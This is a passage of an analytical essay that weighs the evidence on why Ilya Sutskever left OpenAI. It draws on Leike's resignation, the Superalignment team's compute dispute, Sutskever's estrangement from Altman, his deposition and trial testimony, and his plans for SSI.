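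This is a reasonable position on how to do safety research, since researchers can learn things from an existing model that they can't learn by theorising about one nobody has built. OpenAI also kept working on safety after it closed the team. It reassigned the remaining members within the company, and Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of them were able to continue similar projects. In the same month, OpenAI set up a committee to advise on safety and security decisions.

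But the statement does not address the complaint about compute. In July 2023 OpenAI had said that the new team's work would come "in addition to" its efforts to make current models safer, so more testing of current models cannot count towards the 20%. Goldman noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun considered the fear of AGI overblown, and someone who agreed might think OpenAI was right to use its chips elsewhere. OpenAI could hardly make that argument itself, because it had warned of human extinction when it announced the team.

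### What Leike's reasons show about Sutskever's

Leike is the best comparison for Sutskever, because the two men led the same team and left in the same week. By his own account, Leike left because OpenAI neglected safety. His resignation supports Hinton's third premise, that someone in Sutskever's position who cared about safety would leave for that reason.

The comparison between Leike and Sutskever is weaker than the dates of their departures suggest. Leike ran the team during the months when, according to most of Kahn's sources, its shortage of compute was getting worse, while Sutskever was away from the team. Sutskever had also tried to remove the chief executive, which gave him a reason to leave that Leike did not have.

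Leike may also have left partly because Sutskever did. If only Sutskever could get compute for the team, his resignation ended any hope that he would return and do so, which gave Leike less reason to stay. In that case, the two could have left within days of each other for different reasons.

About half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff were still there in August 2024, by Kokotajlo's count. Concern about safety evidently did not make everyone leave, so Sutskever's concern and OpenAI's broken promise of compute are not enough to establish why he left.

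## What Sutskever has said about leaving

Kahn reported that Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement in November 2023, about six months before he resigned. According to some reports, he still led the Superalignment team remotely during those months. Kahn's sources denied this and said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and gave it no direction.

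### Absence and estrangement

When Altman returned, he wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and hoped they would keep working together, though Sutskever would leave the board. But Fortune (2023) relayed a Business Insider report of 8 December that Sutskever was in limbo and had become "invisible" at the company. Musk was already suggesting that Sutskever move to Tesla or xAI.

His disappearance fed a rumour that he had come across something alarming in OpenAI's research. *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that "What did Ilya see?" became a common refrain among AI researchers. Reuters had reported that Altman's firing might be linked to a secret project on AI reasoning. Bartlett similarly suggested to Hinton that Sutskever knew something. Sutskever's testimony gives the rumour little support, since he had been considering Altman's removal for at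 least a year and his known accusations concern Altman's honesty and management.

WIRED reported that, on the day Sutskever testified at the trial, a lawyer for OpenAI said he had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the failed removal, although they had tried to repair the relationship. It also reported Brockman's recollection that he and Sutskever had once been "joined at the hip". OpenAI benefits from presenting the rift as personal, but Sutskever's deposition also supports the account of an estrangement. By October 2025, he had not spoken to Altman for ten months to a year, or to Brockman for about fifteen months.

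This history supports an alternative to Hinton's explanation, which is that the failed removal had already ended Sutskever's role and his resignation only made that official. By May 2024 he had no board seat and no contact with the team he was supposed to lead, and he had made written accusations against the company's two most powerful executives. Most people in that position would leave, regardless of what they thought of their employer's safety work.

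Kahn does not report whether OpenAI kept Sutskever out or he stayed away by choice, so the rival explanation is incomplete. If he stayed away because he did not want to build AGI under a man he distrusted, a safety concern was still part of the reason.

### The farewell post and the replies

Sutskever announced his departure on X on 14 May 2024. In the post, which People Matters quotes, he called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful". He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati, with Pachocki leading its research.

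That confidence is hard to take at face value. Six months earlier, Sutskever had thought Altman was unfit to control AGI, and he has since repeated his charges against Altman under oath. He may have changed his mind for a while in early 2024, but he was more likely being polite, so the post is weak evidence against Hinton's claim. The project was real, though. Sutskever announced SSI with two co-founders 36 days later, so he was probably already planning something like it when he wrote the post.

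Altman told staff the same day that "Ilya and OpenAI are going to part ways", without saying who wanted the split. In the message, which OpenAI (2024) published, he called Sutskever "a dear friend" and said Sutskever had "something personally meaningful" to work on. The near-identical wording suggests that the two sides had agreed on what to say. If OpenAI's lawyer was right about the estrangement, both men overstated how friendly the parting was.

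Leike announced his own departure within hours, at first writing only "I resigned". Commentators then began to connect the departures. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, whose post Hetzner reproduces, counted Sutskever among four prominent safety-focused people who had left and asked whether the public should worry. The question was fair, but Marcus based it on the pattern of departures, not on anything Sutskever had written.

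OpenAI may then have tried to get him back. Windows Central retells a Wall Street Journal report that Brockman and Murati visited Sutskever at home with letters from his colleagues. Altman also visited, and said he was disappointed that the company had not found a role for him. Sutskever seemed close to agreeing when Brockman phoned to withdraw the offer, because OpenAI could not find him a suitable position.

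If the report is accurate, it counts against Hinton's claim, and just as much against the idea that Sutskever had a project he could pursue only elsewhere. Someone who had resigned in protest at OpenAI's neglect of safety would probably not have considered returning so soon unless OpenAI offered him better terms for safety work, and the report mentions only the difficulty of finding him a role.

### The answers under oath

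In Sutskever's October 2025 deposition, Musk's lawyer Molo asked him why he had left OpenAI. "Ultimately, I had a big new vision," Sutskever replied, and said that it had felt "more suitable for a new company". Molo did not follow up and turned to the value of Sutskever's OpenAI shares, because he wanted to show that Sutskever had a financial interest in the defendant.

A few minutes later Molo asked what SSI was for. Sutskever said it was "to do a new and different kind of research". When Molo asked what that meant, Sutskever said he had a new idea of how to do things and wanted to try it. He did not mention safety in either answer.

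CTech wrote in its summary of the deposition that years of tension and doubts about Altman's leadership had led to SSI. Sutskever may see it that way, but he did not make that connection when Molo asked him about leaving. In the published excerpts, nobody asked him whether he would have stayed if OpenAI had done more on safety. The word "ultimately" can introduce the deciding reason among several, and further questions might have brought out the others.

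Sutskever said in the deposition that he expected the person in charge of AGI to be, with very few exceptions, someone skilled in the use of power, and that the choice would be "like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get that position, though worth trying. He said this in late 2025 and may have been less resigned about it when he left in 2024. But if he already thought so then, his distrust of Altman gave him less reason to move to another company, unless he would run it himself.

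Sutskever testified for about an hour at the trial in May 2026. Reuters, WIRED and ABC7 News mention no question about why he left in their accounts. WIRED's reporters thought he seemed dejected about no longer being involved with OpenAI.

Sutskever defended OpenAI's decision to create a for-profit arm. He testified that donations had been only a partial success and that a machine comparable in size to the human brain would cost "a lot of dollars". "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he told the judge. ABC7 News also quotes him as saying that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure". So he does not seem to have left in protest at OpenAI's pursuit of money itself, though he could still have objected to how OpenAI spent it. Hinton's contrast between people interested in safety and people interested in profits therefore fits him poorly.

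### Reasons for reticence

Sutskever's statements are weak evidence against a safety motive, because he had several reasons to say the same things even if he had left over safety.

The first is the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI had departing employees sign. The standard version barred them from criticising the company for life, and even acknowledging the agreement violated it, according to a May 2024 *Vox* report quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI soon promised to release former employees from it, except where it was mutual, meaning the company had also agreed not to criticise them. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the story, later wrote that Sutskever's agreement was mutual.

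If Piper is right, the general release did not free Sutskever, and he may still have been under the agreement when he gave interviews about SSI. It is unclear when he signed it, so it may not have covered the farewell post. The agreement could also explain why he does not discuss OpenAI with Hinton at their lunches. But it would have kept him quiet about any grievance, even a purely personal one, so his silence is not evidence of a safety motive either.

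He also has a financial stake in OpenAI. At the trial he valued it at about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025, Reuters reported. With OpenAI's for-profit arm valued at about $850 billion, he owns roughly 0.8% of it and would lose about $70 million for every 1% fall in its value. Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake. The judge refused but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him.

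His legal fees matter less. He said in the deposition that he had received no bills and that OpenAI was probably paying, because he did not know who else would be. Companies often cover such costs for former directors and officers. He also said that nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers and that he had not discussed the deposition with anyone there. His lawyer instructed him not to give a figure for his shares, but when Molo asked why he had left, she made only a routine objection and let him answer.

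However, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He was testifying in a lawsuit in which Musk sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. If Sutskever had cared only about the value of his shares, he would have tried to soften that testimony.

This shows that Sutskever was willing to hurt OpenAI when he had to answer a direct question, but not that he would volunteer a new accusation. Molo had the memo about Altman in front of him, so Sutskever could hardly deny having written it. No document is known to record why he resigned, so he could give a true but incomplete answer without any risk of contradiction. His sworn answer is good evidence that he had a new vision, but much weaker evidence that he had no other reason for leaving.

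### Whether the new vision was about safety

Sutskever's new vision could have been a safety-related reason to leave, since the stated aim of the company he founded to pursue it is safe superintelligence. But wanting to work on safety in a new way is different from leaving because an employer neglects it. A doctor may leave a hospital to found a cancer institute without thinking the hospital treats its cancer patients badly.

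Sutskever's comments on SSI's research suggest that much of the vision is technical. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that today's AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours and notices his own mistakes without a teacher to score him. Sutskever believes that some principle of machine learning accounts for the difference. He has ideas about what it is but would not share them, because companies no longer discuss such things freely.

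This may be the "new idea" he mentioned in the deposition. It is mainly about making AI more capable, though it could also help with safety, since an AI that generalises badly may misapply the goals its makers taught it. If Sutskever believed he had found such a principle, he would have had reason to start a company even if OpenAI's safety work had been excellent.

Sutskever came closer to a complaint about companies like OpenAI when he discussed SSI's original plan, a "straight shot" to superintelligence without selling weaker products along the way. He told Patel that companies in the market have to take part in a "rat race" that forces them into difficult trade-offs, and that it would be nice to focus on research and "come out only when we are ready". He also argued that SSI, which had raised $3 billion, was less far behind its rivals in research compute than it seemed, because they use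 much of their compute to serve customers and have to put researchers to work on product features.

Leike had similarly complained that OpenAI prioritized products over safety. Sutskever was talking about AI companies in general, and partly about research of every kind, but OpenAI was the company he knew best. If he had these trade-offs in mind when he said that his vision suited a new company, then OpenAI's priorities were part of the reason he left. He need only have thought that a company with products to sell was a poor place for this work, not that OpenAI was reckless.

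By the time of the interview he was less sure of the plan. Asked whether SSI still intended a straight shot, he said "Maybe", and explained that the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time to build and because the world benefits from seeing powerful AI in use. Even under the original plan, he said, SSI would release its system gradually. He compared the system to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn, and said it would learn jobs partly by trial and error after deployment.

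When Patel asked how SSI would make superintelligence go well, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". He said people find it hard to imagine a much more powerful AI, so companies have to show it to them. Altman and Brockman defended a similar view in their reply to Leike, that developers learn about safety from real systems.

Sutskever said he had changed his mind about gradual release over the past year, after he left OpenAI. In May 2024 he presumably saw less value in it, and he may have disagreed with Altman about it. If that disagreement helped drive him out, he left partly over safety, though the issue was how to release powerful AI, not the compute that Hinton mentioned.
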